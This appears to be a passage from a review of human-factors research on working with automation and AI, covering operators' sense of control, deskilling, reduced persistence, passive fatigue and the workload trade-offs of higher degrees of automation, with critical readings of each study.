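A message then appeared after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds to report whether the conflict was over. At each higher level of automation, people judged this delay to be longer and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The step from the lowest level to the second is the most relevant to autonomy, because the person still entered the heading and pressed the button but no longer made the decision. Losing the decision alone weakened their sense of agency on both measures.

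The size of this effect is uncertain for several reasons. Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. At the highest level of automation, people pressed nothing, so they were judging the time between a signal from the software and the message, not between their own action and its effect. Choosing a heading may also have distracted people from the passing of time, which could make a delay seem shorter whether or not they felt in control. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), but each correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each level, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would also correlate strongly.

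### When assistance increases felt control

A later study, *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), found no steady decline in the sense of control. Across two experiments, sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that the computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. If someone was 100 pixels off centre, the cursor appeared 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done.

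People felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for manual control. They felt less in control than with manual control only at 95% and 100%.

Ueda and colleagues explain this by saying that people compare what they expect to see with what they actually see. A little help improves the result without making it surprising, so people credit themselves. With a lot of help, the cursor follows the bar so closely that people can no longer believe they are responsible. Not knowing about the help is probably not the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance increased people's sense of control even when they knew about it.

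The two experiments are compatible because Berberian's software removed whole steps from the person's job, while Ueda's participants kept moving the joystick throughout and the computer corrected the result. A driver whose car gently corrects the steering to stay in its lane is in much the same position as Ueda's participants. The operator of the search aircraft, who gives an order every few minutes, is closer to Berberian's. The 90% figure is also a reduction in tracking error, not a share of decisions, so it does not show that an operator who makes one decision in ten will feel in control.

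### A less reliable machine and a stronger sense of control

Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, varied how often a machine was right. People saw a cloud of moving dots and had to press a left or right arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose freely, and on others they had to press the key the machine selected. On half the trials the machine displayed how confident it was. After each key press, they heard a sound and estimated the delay between the two. The researchers analysed results from 34 of the 40 participants.

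Binding was strongest with the least reliable machine. People underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds with that machine and 127 with the most reliable one. This difference appeared only when the machine displayed its confidence (184 versus 121 milliseconds). The paper's abstract reports a greater sense of agency with the machine that displayed its confidence, but the analysis found no overall effect of the display on binding.

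Average confidence that the choice was correct, by contrast, rose from 5.40 to 5.89 on an eight-point scale as the machine became more reliable. Much of this rise came on trials where the machine had chosen, so it was largely confidence in the machine's answers. People also found the more reliable machines more useful.

The researchers suggest that people put more mental effort into the task when they know the machine performs poorly, and that binding reflects this effort. That is plausible, but it makes binding a doubtful guide for designers, because an operator who works hard to watch a bad machine could show more binding than one who works comfortably with a good machine. When the machine did not display its confidence, binding was stronger when the machine chose for people (156 milliseconds) than when they chose for themselves (121 milliseconds). If binding simply measured felt control,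 this result would mean that people felt more in control when they had no choice.

The review by Pagliari and colleagues proposes that explanations make people feel more in control, which in turn makes a machine more acceptable. The experiment also complicates this idea, because the least reliable machine produced the strongest binding but received the lowest ratings for usefulness.

### Loss of skill among experienced doctors

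The best-known recent evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

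The researchers compared only examinations without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure, or the doctors may have been busier. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, which is also below the rate before the centres introduced AI. This is surprisingly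 low, because Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, but a change in the patients would also explain both low rates.

Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience also seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The researchers suggest that doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. If so, they had kept the skill but were using it less well, and might need something other than retraining. The researchers did not ask the doctors whether they felt less able, so the study cannot establish whether their self-efficacy fell.

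### Learning to program with AI

A person can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All the developers then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

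The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a developer most needs when supervising an AI that writes it.

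Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

Shen and Tamkin asked participants how much they thought they had learned, but did not measure self-efficacy. The group without AI gave higher ratings, so the developers who had relied on AI seem to have had some idea that they had learned less. This is encouraging because developers who know about a gap in their knowledge can ask for help or check more carefully.

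### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether help makes people reluctant to act alone. In three experiments, 1,222 people recruited online solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone faced the same three problems alone. People could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

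| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. That experiment is more trustworthy than the first because, in the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak students could meet that threshold with AI but not without it, so the AI group probably kept more of them.

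In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% among those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so weaker fraction skills are less likely to explain the difference, but the answer-seekers may still have cared less about the task.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work seem slower and harder, and that people who never work alone do not find out what they are capable of. The second idea is close to Bandura's account of self-efficacy, but the experiments did not measure what people believed about their own ability. Some of the skipping may also have a simpler explanation, since the AI group had practised less and people are more likely to skip a problem they can't solve. Participants also lost nothing by skipping,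 whereas an operator with a stranded aircraft has a strong reason to try.

### Confidence and checking at work

In a survey for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of work with AI from 319 people who used it at least weekly. For each example, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, which is close to a measure of self-efficacy. They also rated their confidence in the AI and reported whether they had thought critically, for instance by checking its output.

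People said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples (59%). They were more likely to say so when they were confident in themselves, and less likely when they were confident in the AI. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern in a simulated plant thirty years earlier, but for manual control rather than checking. However, these are self-reports, and self-confident people may be more inclined to say that they think critically.

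The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show that AI reduces self-confidence. It is just as possible that people who already doubted themselves checked less. Shen and Tamkin cite the survey as finding that workers reported lower confidence when using AI, which goes further than the design allows.

| Study | Self-efficacy | Skill | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Not measured | Adenomas found without AI | Not measured |
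| Shen and Tamkin | Not measured, though people rated their own learning | Quiz without AI | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Not measured | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
| Lee and colleagues | One rating per task | Not measured | Self-reported critical thinking |

No study in the table measured both self-efficacy and skill, so none can show whether people's beliefs about their abilities changed as those abilities did. Researchers could test the middle of the chain by giving two equally skilled groups of operators different feedback, so that only their self-efficacy differed, and then timing how long each group took to overrule a faulty decision by the machine.

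### When a capable machine raises confidence

Some people object that good technology usually builds confidence rather than reduces it, because a capable machine lets people succeed at things they would otherwise fail at. For example, a nervous new operator might accept a difficult search because the aircraft can handle bad weather by itself.

As assistance increased, participants in Ueda and colleagues' study rated their own performance higher, even at levels where they felt less in control. But their confidence had little to do with their ability. In the study's example recordings, the participant's own joystick movements strayed further from the target as assistance rose beyond 80%.

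Such confidence can be accurate for average performance with the machine but too high for performance without it. Suppose an operator completes 95% of searches with the machine's help and would complete 60% without it. If the machine fails on one search in 100, the overall success rate is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 94.7%. An operator who expects to succeed 95% of the time is therefore nearly right on average. But when the machine fails and the operator must rely on their own ability, that expectation is 35 percentage points too high.

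People have more reason to be confident in their own ability when a machine has helped them learn. In Liu's second experiment, people who asked the AI for hints solved 76% of the final problems without it, about the same as those who never had AI, so they had little reason to trust themselves less. Practising how to handle a rare failure twenty times in a simulator may likewise give an operator justified confidence.

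Lower confidence can also be justified. Operators who know they have lost skill may call a colleague or ask for practice, while those who haven't noticed may attempt a takeover they cannot manage. Low confidence does the most harm when the operator is still skilled, particularly in an emergency when nobody else is available.

Operators of autonomous machines will find it especially hard to know whether they can recognise an unsound decision. For example, an operator who has approved 100 detours, all of them sound, has a perfect record, but would have the same record after approving them without looking. To find out whether they can recognise an unsound detour, operators need to have faced some.

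## Keeping up effort and managing fatigue and worry

An operator with the skill and confidence to override a machine still has to be paying attention when it goes wrong. Flying by hand helps pilots stay attentive because the aircraft soon drifts if they stop trying. Someone supervising an automated system gets few such reminders, so they have to decide how much effort to put into monitoring and when to step in.

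Suppose an operator supervises four search aircraft, and each takes 10 seconds to check. Checking all four every minute takes two-thirds of the shift, and a bad detour goes unseen for about 30 seconds on average. Checking them every five minutes takes 13% of the shift, but a bad detour goes unseen for about two and a half minutes on average. On most shifts there is no bad detour, so the operator doesn't find out whether they are checking too often or too rarely.

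### Active and passive fatigue

In 2001 the psychologists Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue that a task can cause. Active fatigue comes from making continuous adjustments for a long time, as when steering through heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never needs a physical response. Automation that reduces workload should relieve active fatigue but may cause passive fatigue.

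In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013) tested this distinction in two experiments. In the first, 108 students spent 10, 30 or 50 minutes in a driving simulator. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind. Another sat in a fully automated car and watched for a failure symbol that never appeared. The rest drove normally. All filled in the Dundee questionnaire before and after the drive.

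Task engagement fell in all three groups, but most in the automated car, where the students also reported the lowest workload. Distress rose most among the students who had to deal with the wind.

In the second experiment, 168 students drove in the same three ways for 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers then switched off the wind and the automation, and everyone drove normally along a straight road. After about two and a half minutes, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

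| Group | Kind of fatigue | Size of the drop in engagement (first experiment) | Average braking time (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts of wind | Active | 0.14 | 1.16 seconds |
| Normal driving | Comparison group | 0.32 | 1.22 seconds |
| Full automation | Passive | 0.74 | 1.38 seconds |

Partial eta squared, the measure used for the drop in engagement, is an effect size that runs from 0 to 1. Drivers from the automated car braked 0.16 seconds later than those who had driven normally, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 4.4 metres in that time. They also took 1.02 seconds to start steering away from the van, compared with 0.65 seconds for drivers who had dealt with the wind. Most of the students hit the van, including all 28 who had spent half an hour in the automated car.

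Before the van appeared, drivers who had been in the automated car steered more steadily than those who had driven in wind, so steady steering was a poor sign of alertness.

Lack of practice may explain some of the slow reactions. By the time the van appeared, students from the automated car had driven the simulator by hand for less than six minutes, including a practice drive, while the others had driven it for at least 15. The steady course kept by the students from the automated car suggests they had got used to the steering, but they may have been less used to the brakes than the others.

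The automated car was also a simple machine that followed an empty lane, so the experiments show that people can quickly disengage when they have little to do, but not that a machine's choices tire them. An aircraft that picks its own detours might even be more interesting to watch than the car.

Letting drivers decide when to use automation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Matthews's *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention* describes an experiment with 184 drivers, some of whom could switch on full automation for short periods. These drivers were slower than the others to steer away from an emergency. Among them, distress rose more in the 44 who used the automation than in the 49 who did not, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

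### Depleted attention or poorly matched effort

Researchers have two main explanations for why people perform worse after a long, dull task. One is that the task uses up a limited supply of attention, as Joel Warm argued for vigilance tasks. The other is that people have enough attention left but put in too little effort because the task seems easy.

These explanations lead to opposite predictions. If attention has run low, tired people should have the most trouble when the task becomes harder. But if they are misjudging how much effort to make, they should have the most trouble when the task is easy, and making it harder might help.

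Most of the driving evidence supports the effort explanation. Saxby and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which tired drivers steered less accurately on straight roads but not on bends, and made fewer small corrections on the straight sections. In later experiments that Matthews summarises, drivers who answered text messages while the car drove itself reacted faster to an emergency afterwards, while answering messages during normal driving slowed their reactions. If the automated drive had used up their attention, the extra task should have slowed them there too.

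The two-hour drone simulation by Lin's research group supports the same conclusion. The students' accuracy recovered near the end without a rest, so they probably still had attention to spare.

Evidence for depleted attention comes mainly from vigilance tasks. Matthews reports that more engaged people detect more signals, but only if the task demands a lot of attention. In one experiment, 462 people took a short vigilance test and then monitored a military display for an hour. Their engagement correlated with how well they could pick out the signals (0.22 to 0.39 in four versions of the task), but so did their self-reported concentration on doing the task well (0.26 to 0.46). Engaged people may have had more attention available, or they may just have tried harder.

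Saxby and colleagues favour the effort explanation but call it tentative, because they did not vary the difficulty of the final drive. Their questionnaire results also complicate it, because students in the automated car said they had focused on the task about as much as those who drove normally, and they did not report avoiding it more. If the students in the automated car were putting in too little effort, they were probably not doing so deliberately.

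The psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of fatigue suggests how this could happen. According to Hockey, people on a monotonous task gradually lose track of their goal. When a driver is steering by hand, each gust of wind is a reminder to keep the car in its lane, but a driver in an automated car has to remember to stay alert unprompted.

*Fatigue, automation and autonomy*, a book chapter on drivers and operators of uncrewed vehicles, concludes that depleted attention and poorly regulated effort may both be common in automated work. An operator whose attention is depleted needs a rest, while one who is making too little effort may need more to do.

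### Overload, criticism and worry

Operators have to manage their feelings as well as their effort. In the drone experiment by Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, all 68 students experienced both overload and criticism, half starting with overload and half with criticism. Before each ten-minute stressful trial, they completed an easier five-minute control trial.

In the control trials, students guided two simulated drones around hazards to their targets and looked for objects there. In the overload trial, they had six drones, more targets and hazards, and 45 seconds instead of 60 before each target expired. In the criticism trial, they had two drones again, but a message about their performance appeared every 30 seconds. About two-thirds of the messages were negative, such as "You are not meeting expectations", and the rest were neutral. The messages did not depend on how well the student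 was doing.

| Measure | Overload | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Distress and reported workload | Large rise | Smaller rise |
| Task engagement | Slight rise | Fall |
| Worry | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fast brain activity (beta and gamma waves) | Rise | Rise |
| Assigned targets reached | 57% (control trial 77%) | 77% (control trial 70%) |
| Objects found at those targets | 84% (control trial 85%) | 85% (control trial 87%) |

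Criticism discouraged the students but had little effect on their results. Blood flow to the brain was also slowest during criticism, which fits the loss of engagement. A manager who looked only at performance would have noticed the overload but probably not the discouragement. The criticism trial lasted twice as long as its control trial, but this is unlikely to explain the fall in engagement, because engagement rose slightly in the overload trial, which was just as long.

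The researchers had expected criticism to make the students worry more. It did not, perhaps because the task kept them busy. Their average worry score was 13.7 before they started and 6.0 in the control trials. An operator with nothing to do for fifty minutes has more time to worry, but may not worry more. In Saxby's experiments, worry fell slightly overall, and the automated car made no clear difference.

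The effect of worry seemed to depend on how students felt about worrying. Some people worry about their own worrying, and tend to agree with statements such as "I have difficulty clearing my mind of repetitive thoughts". During the criticism trial, the more worried students with this tendency were, the simpler the routes they planned around the hazards. Students without it planned more detailed routes as their worry increased. Blood oxygen in the front of the brain followed the same pattern, while fast brain activity showed the reverse.

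Matthews and colleagues suggest that worry can make people try harder, unless they put that effort into controlling the worry. If so, one operator anxious about missing a bad detour might watch the aircraft more closely, while another might become preoccupied with the anxiety.

This finding is provisional because the detail of a route is an indirect measure of effort, and the pattern did not appear in the number of targets reached or objects found. The researchers also tested many measures, which they warn increases the risk of chance findings. The students planned the drones' routes themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether autonomous drones would cause more or less stress.

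In the same study, students prone to anxious thoughts worried more than others when criticized, but not when overloaded. Persistent students coped better with overload, but persistence made no clear difference to how they coped with criticism.

### When the calm stretches disappear

Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do. In *The potential mental health effects of remote control in an autonomous maritime world*, Tam, Hopcraft and colleagues (2021) argue that automation could also leave ship operators with only difficult work. Most of a voyage is calm, with stressful periods near ports, in bad weather or when something breaks. Current technology can take over much of the calm part but still needs people for the rest. Shipping companies may then expect one crew on shore to look after several ships.

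Suppose a ten-day voyage includes 12 hours of demanding work, or 5% of the time. If a shore crew handled only the demanding hours of ten such ships, it would do demanding work half the time, even though no ship had become harder to handle. The tasks would also be unconnected. A crew on board has days to get to know its ship and the weather, but a shore crew might go straight from a storm in one ocean to an engine failure in another.

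Tam and colleagues raise this as a concern but do not test it. They cite a survey of seafarers on short sea and coastal routes, which have less calm time between stressful periods. These seafarers were more fatigued, and 52.6% of respondents said the stressful conditions could be dangerous. Tam and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison with remote control.

Their worry about moving between ships has better support. In accident data from 1989 to 1999, fatigue-related incidents happened mainly in the first week of a voyage and the first four hours of a watch, even in calm conditions on long routes. Crews seem most vulnerable before they fully understand the situation, and a shore crew that keeps switching ships would often be in that position.

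It is less clear that calm stretches help people recover. Students in Saxby's study became less engaged during half an hour of watching a car drive itself, so a quiet watch is not the same as a break. Seafarers may benefit more from easy routine work, or from time when they don't have to watch anything. Tam and colleagues point out that shore crews could work normal office shifts and go home afterwards, so they could have more of that time than seafarers do. Whether they get enough rest will depend largely on how many ships the company assigns them.

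Office workers may face a similar problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, reports psychologists' warnings that AI removes the mindless tasks people's brains need in order to recover.

### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Several surveys in 2026 asked whether working with AI is mentally tiring. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers for the consultancy BCG. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point had mental fatigue from excessive "use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The question combines three activities, so the 14% doesn't measure how many people were tired from oversight.

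In the survey reported by Fortune (2026), workers whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. This does not show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with harder jobs may also have more AI output to check.

The same survey found lower burnout, but not lower mental fatigue, where AI had replaced routine work. This gives little support to the idea that people need dull tasks to recover, since losing those tasks should then have increased burnout. The benefit may also be separate from the strain of oversight, since according to BCG's summary, AI can spare workers emotional exhaustion but also requires intense mental oversight. A later BCG survey of 11,749 office workers in 14 countries likewise found that AI improved people's experience of work but made it more mentally demanding, as Malinga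 (2026) reports in *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands*.

Fatigue may also continue after work. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *When AI works, employees worry*, surveyed 642 people who worked at least partly from home and used AI every week. Those who delegated more to AI were more likely to keep thinking about its progress and possible mistakes outside working hours (correlation 0.55). People who did this also dwelt on work more (0.45) and recovered less well (−0.35). The link between thinking about the AI and dwelling on work was not significantly weaker among people who preferred to keep work and home separate.

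Zhang and colleagues surveyed people twice, seven weeks apart, but measured concern about the AI, recovery and dwelling on work in the same questionnaire, so their data cannot show which came first. Poor sleepers, for example, might worry more about everything, including AI. The study's statistical model also fits the answers almost perfectly, which is unusual for a survey, so the results need repeating with other workers.

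Oversight may be tiring partly because workers have to deal with AI errors and false alarms. In interviews for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* (2026), nurses said they had to check AI output for invented citations and wrong drug information, and deal with frequent false alarms from other systems. This added to their mental fatigue and offset some of the time AI saved. But AI can also make work less exhausting. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (2026), found that AI that assists workers was generally associated with less burnout when it reduced paperwork, workload or mental demands, particularly in health care.

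In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers leave almost all the work of oversight to users, while long use of AI weakens the abilities users need for it. They want developers to treat these users' needs as just as important as the agents' capability. This is a position paper, but its claim that the work falls mostly on users is consistent with what the nurses described.

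Surveys and interviews cannot show how tired the same people would have been without AI. The driving and drone experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, but their participants were students who spent an hour or two on a simulated task. A more direct experiment would randomly assign office workers to write reports themselves or check reports written by AI, and measure their fatigue over several weeks. Researchers would also need to plant mistakes in the AI's reports and count how many each person caught, because someone who approves every report without reading it may not get tired.

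## What comparisons of more and less automated systems show

An autonomous machine can puzzle, tire or discourage its operator and still be easier to work with than the machine it replaces, because it also does some of the operator's work. To find out whether the total demand rises, researchers have to compare people who work with more and less automated machines.

### The argument that demands rise

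Matthews and colleagues presented a list of challenges in 2016 rather than a formal argument, but their list suggests one:

1. Autonomous systems are more complex and less predictable than traditional automation.
2. People remain responsible for what these systems do.
3. To meet that responsibility, people have to understand the system, judge it somewhat as they would judge a colleague, and regulate their own effort, attention and mood.
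4. Autonomous systems therefore demand more of people than traditional automation does.

Autonomous systems seem less predictable than traditional automation, but they are not always more complex for the operator. Experienced pilots misunderstood the autothrottle on flight 214 even though engineers had written down all its rules, whereas a machine that accepts goals may need fewer settings. Unpredictability is still a problem in current products. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports on an independent 1,000-mile test of Tesla's driving software. The testers found that the car handled itself dramatically better but still made unpredictable mistakes in planning routes and choosing lanes.

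Large conventional systems can be unpredictable too. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If so, a traditional nuclear plant may surprise its operators more than a small autonomous drone would.

People usually remain responsible for more automated systems, but the responsibility can move from one person to another. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tesla told drivers who tried FSD Beta, an early version of its software, that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must be ready to act. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such duty, because the company and its remote staff have taken it on. A study of the passenger alone would therefore miss any demands that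 had moved to them.

The evidence on what this responsibility requires is uneven. Like Bainbridge, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes monitoring as work that differs from controlling a process and requires people to compare what they see with what they have learned to expect.

The need for self-regulation is clear when people fail to regulate themselves. Drivers told Nordhoff and colleagues that they had become complacent with Tesla's older Autopilot system. Some let their minds wander or fell asleep, and some put weights on the steering wheel to defeat the check for their hands. A sleeping driver has almost no workload, but the car needs as much supervision as before, so low workload can mean that a person is not meeting the demand. The need for social judgement is harder to test, because most of the machines in these comparisons do not behave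 much like colleagues.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the machine may remove more work than it adds. The argument needs a further premise comparing the work added with the work removed.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Most of the evidence on that balance comes from experiments that vary the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. For example, software on a search aircraft could pick out unusual camera images, combine them into an estimate of where the boat is, choose where to look next, and fly there. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more of any stage.

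In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and lowers workload while it works, but makes the consequences worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch.

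Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by each result. They gave conditions tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if a result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

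| Result | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | Better |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Main task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |

Tau measures only how consistent a pattern is. An average of +0.51 means that more automation usually went with better performance, but each improvement could have been small.

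The workload result is the weakest of the five. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload, and four found no difference. The published table gives a p value of 0.056, but the test statistic beside it (t = −1.28 across 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11, so the fall in workload could easily be due to chance. The situation awareness result is also borderline, with a p value of about 0.05.

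The team then looked at six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also recommended or chose an action. The trade-off was much sharper in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team suggests that people who still choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments tested performance after a failure, and members of the same team ran both, so the −0.90 estimate is too uncertain to show where designers should stop automating.

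### Resolving the conflicts that software missed

A newer and much larger experiment tested whether people do worse at taking over from a higher degree of automation than from a lower one. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. They had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft pass too close to each other.

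Half the students had software that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. They had to work out which pairs would conflict and tell one aircraft to climb. The other half had software that did all of this itself. Both programs handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to notice and resolve by hand.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate effect (standardised difference d = 0.46). An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-nautical-mile minimum separation. But these students were not statistically significantly less likely to resolve the conflicts. Their workload was somewhat lower, but not significantly so (p = 0.08).

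The experiment therefore matches part of the 2014 pattern. People were slower to take over from the more automated system, but no less accurate, and any reduction in workload was small. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they cannot say whether losing it caused the delay. Students using the less automated system, however, intervened more often when two aircraft were not going to conflict.

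The students' workload ratings suggest that having too much to do can contribute to poor takeovers. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. This adds to the common explanation that people with too little to do stop paying attention.

The students' ratings of trust are harder to interpret. In an earlier experiment with the more automated software, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) found that people with average or high trust took over more slowly when their trust rose. The 2025 experiment did not find this slowing, and students in it resolved more missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average.

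### A dispute about nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, so the results may not apply to experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) asked licensed crews to carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

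Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation guided crews through procedures for a pressure relief system, and the "failure" was a valve that did not close. The guidance software kept working, so it may well have helped the crews deal with the valve. The situation awareness measure covered whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

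The objection about the valve convincingly defends the meta-analysis, but it also suggests a limit to the trade-off, because real operators deal with broken equipment as well as broken software. More automation might help them with a stuck valve but leave them worse off when the automation itself fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether their pattern holds in complex real work.

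### Low workload in a Tesla

Supervising an automated car on a real motorway can be undemanding. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) studied nine employees of a car company who had advanced driver training but had never used Tesla's Autopilot. Each made two drives of about 32 minutes on British motorways, following another car, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed.

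Average workload on the TLX was 21 out of 100 after the first drive and 16 after the second. Average heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute. But one person's workload averaged about 45 over the two drives.

The researchers did not include a drive without Autopilot, and with only nine people they did not test whether the changes were statistically significant. Workload may have fallen because the drivers got used to the experiment as well as the car. Heikoop and colleagues cite studies in which heart rate fell over time during ordinary driving.

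The drives were also uneventful. The nine people took control 13 times, six of those times because Autopilot had not anticipated a car merging in front, and no dangerous situation occurred. The study therefore measured supervision when little went wrong. Traffic and experience also affect the scores. Heikoop and colleagues list scores from another road study of Autopilot that ranged from 10 for experienced users on an empty highway to 43 for new users on a busy city ring road.

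Comparisons with manual driving are less favourable to automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. But drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on.

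The measures of workload did not always agree. In the road study with scores from 10 to 43, drivers reported lower workload with Autopilot than without it, but they reacted more slowly to a test signal, which suggests higher workload.

Drivers may also use any attention they free up to do something else. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) points out that drivers of highly automated cars can do other tasks, while those using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road. With either system, drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving.

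### A low average and a high peak

Supervising an automated system can involve both low workload on an ordinary drive and poor performance after a failure. Suppose manual work has a steady load of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. When a machine takes over, the load of supervising it is 20 for 95% of the time and 90 for the other 5%, when something goes wrong. The average load is then 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 90 = 23.5, less than half that of manual work, but the peak load rises from 50 to 90.

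Suppose the operator can cope with a load of up to 80. Manual work never exceeds this limit, but supervision exceeds it for 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift, when mistakes are most likely to matter. Emergencies would have to fill about 43% of the shift before the average load of supervision matched that of manual work, so a manager who looked only at averages would probably miss the problem.

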